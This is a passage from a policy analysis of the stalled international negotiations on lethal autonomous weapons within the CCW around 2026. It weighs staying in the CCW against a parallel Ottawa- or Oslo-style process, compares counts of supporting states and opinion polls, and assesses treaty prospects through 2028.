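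The most likely failure is a treaty that its members adopt quickly but that hardly affects the armies using the weapons. Major powers seldom join later. China did join the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, after abstaining in 2013, but the United States, Russia and China all remain outside the landmine, cluster munitions and nuclear ban treaties.

### The case for staying

In an August statement before the CCW review conference, the United Nations and the ICRC said the conference "offers the clearest path available" towards binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The 42 states that declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate also offered to do so "within the CCW", according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots.

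The best reason to stay in the CCW is that it is the only forum where the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all drafting the same text. Staying also has little downside in the short term, since the group will be drafting until 2028 anyway, and every detailed provision it agrees on could go into a treaty negotiated elsewhere. If supporters of a treaty left now, opponents could blame them for the failure of the talks.

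The case for staying in the conference was stronger in August than it is now. The conference was supposed to be the clearest path to a treaty, but it ended without even an agreement to negotiate one. The text also keeps getting weaker as the majority tries to satisfy the powers, so supporters who stay may end up endorsing rules that permit the weapons they wanted to ban.

### The case for leaving

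On 14 November, two days before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson of the Norwegian Red Cross told Norwegian radio that she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States accepted any legal restrictions in the CCW. Løvold reports that she wanted Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" inspired by the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Norway has experience with both, having hosted the final negotiations on the landmine treaty and launched the process that led to the cluster munitions treaty. Under her proposal, countries could join the parallel process and remain in the CCW.

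The Future of Life Institute changed its advice within eight weeks. In September it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations to begin in the CCW. On 21 November, in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), it urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard", which suggests the UN General Assembly. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Løvold that the outcome "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework".

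When the previous review conference failed in December 2021, UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, compared the situation to the one that had produced the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Five years later, there is still no such treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, ten weeks after that conference, made European governments less willing to give up weapons. Supporters of a treaty now have a detailed text and four years of General Assembly votes to build on, but the war has also made autonomous weapons more valuable to armies.

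A parallel process could put pressure on the CCW. Its parties refused to negotiate on cluster munitions in 2006 but agreed to in November 2007, nine months after Norway launched its own talks. In March 2026, the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, warned that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if there was no agreement in November (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). He may have had this kind of pressure in mind. But the CCW talks on cluster munitions still failed, partly because states with a stronger treaty had no reason to accept a weaker one.

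Leadership from several regions would help any outside process. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in Inter Press Service's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) that, in his personal view, many delegations increasingly see the EU as "disruptive" and "hypocritical" because it speaks forcefully about Ukraine and says relatively little about Gaza. If he is right, a treaty that looked like a European project would lose support that one led by Mexico or New Zealand could win.

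Since the conference, Spoljaric has addressed the Security Council, and the ICRC has renewed its call for a ban on weapons that target people. The Council could in theory impose rules on every state, but the United States, Russia and China have vetoes there as well.

### How many states want a treaty

Campaigners and journalists quote several totals as if they measured the same thing. They measure different degrees of commitment.

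| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Voted in October 2026 for CCW negotiations on "an instrument" | 163 |
| Have expressed support for a binding instrument | 130 |
| Supported a binding instrument, or were open to one, at the review conference | 98 |
| Accepted the elements as a basis for negotiations by September 2026 | Over 70 |
| Called in October 2026 for a strict negotiating mandate | 50 |
| Proposed a CCW protocol within a year | 7 |

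Stop Killer Robots wrote in a headline that 98 states "support" a binding instrument, but JURIST describes the same count as states "supporting or open to negotiating" one. A government that is open to negotiating a treaty may still reject its contents or insist that the United States join, so the number of firm supporters at the conference was probably below 98.

A stand-alone treaty depends on how many governments would negotiate without the major powers, and none of these totals measures that. The Ottawa and Oslo processes each began with about 50 governments, roughly as many as were in the coalition that Ireland led in October. That coalition includes France, Germany and Italy, so it would have some military weight. But it asked for a mandate in the CCW, and some members might drop out if the talks moved elsewhere.

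### What the polls measure

The public supports a treaty much more strongly than governments do. In a Dynata survey commissioned by the Future of Life Institute and reported by Løvold in October 2026, 94 per cent of Britons backed a treaty to control AI weapons. Support was similarly strong in France and Germany. An Ipsos poll, which the campaign now called Stop Killer Robots commissioned in late 2020, asked people in 28 countries about the use of the weapons rather than a treaty. About six in ten opposed their use and about two in ten supported it.

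Both sponsors campaign for a treaty. The wording also helps explain the gap between the results, because "control" can mean anything from a ban to a safety standard, and few people would object to controlling a weapon. Neither figure measures how many people would still support a treaty if Russia stayed out, and the Ipsos poll predates the full-scale war in Ukraine. Public opinion has had limited effect so far in Britain, which did not join the 50-state call for a strict mandate in the month the 94 per cent figure came out.

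### The prospects for a treaty

A binding CCW protocol by the end of 2028 looks unlikely. Russia would have to accept prohibitions it just had removed from the mandate, and the United States would have to give up its preference for a voluntary text. A non-binding instrument or another extension is more plausible. A treaty outside the CCW has a better chance, but probably not before the current mandate runs out, because many supporters will want to show that they tried for consensus one last time.

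Rauf made a similar forecast on 24 November 2026, though he gave no probability. He told Inter Press Service that a process like Oslo's depends on whether the CCW produces meaningful results in 2027 and 2028 and, if it does not, on whether the pro-treaty majority has the political will to act.

Chesterman is gloomier about global institutions in general. He argues that major change in them "requires crisis", as the United Nations followed the Second World War, though he accepts that governments sometimes act quickly without one, as they did to protect the ozone layer. A massacre by autonomous drones might be such a crisis. But a crisis can also weaken treaties, as when Russia's invasion of Ukraine led neighbouring countries to abandon the landmine treaty. Chesterman also considers whether small, like-minded groups can settle norms that later spread, but doubts that there is enough time for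 this with AI. This approach has worked at least partly for weapons, since the landmine treaty grew from about 50 interested governments to more than 160 members.

The expert group's session in March 2027 will be the first test. If Russia holds up the agenda again, the case for leaving will grow much stronger, because the group has only 20 days for the whole text. If the session starts on time, the draft will be better evidence of whether the opponents are willing to consider a protocol. The return of "prohibitions" or "shall" would suggest that they are, while a draft that only restates existing law would suggest that they are not, even if every delegation praised it.

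The First Committee is likely to consider autonomous weapons again in October 2027, after the group's second session. So far its resolutions have sent the subject back to the CCW or asked for consultations. A resolution convening a treaty conference, with decisions by vote, would be the clearest sign of a move to the General Assembly. Support from France, Germany and other NATO members would matter more than the size of the majority. A stand-alone treaty would look more likely if a government offered to host talks and set a deadline, as Canada and Norway did, but a meeting of supporters without a deadline would be a much weaker sign.

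At the end of the mandate, the group has to recommend a legal form. If only one or two states blocked a finished draft, supporters would have a text to take to another forum and a good reason to do so. Voluntary guidelines that everyone accepted would probably delay a treaty, since hesitant governments could ask for time to see whether the guidelines worked. Extending the mandate again would probably also delay a treaty, unless the extension came with a promise to negotiate a protocol.

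The American position could also change soon after a final vote in 2028. The United States elects a president on 7 November 2028, around the time the CCW parties normally hold their annual meeting, and the winner takes office in January 2029. A change of administration turned the United States from the only opponent of an arms trade treaty in 2006 into a participant in 2009. If the election made a similar change likely, treaty supporters might gain more from a short extension into 2029 than from a vote in 2028, though Russia would still have its veto.
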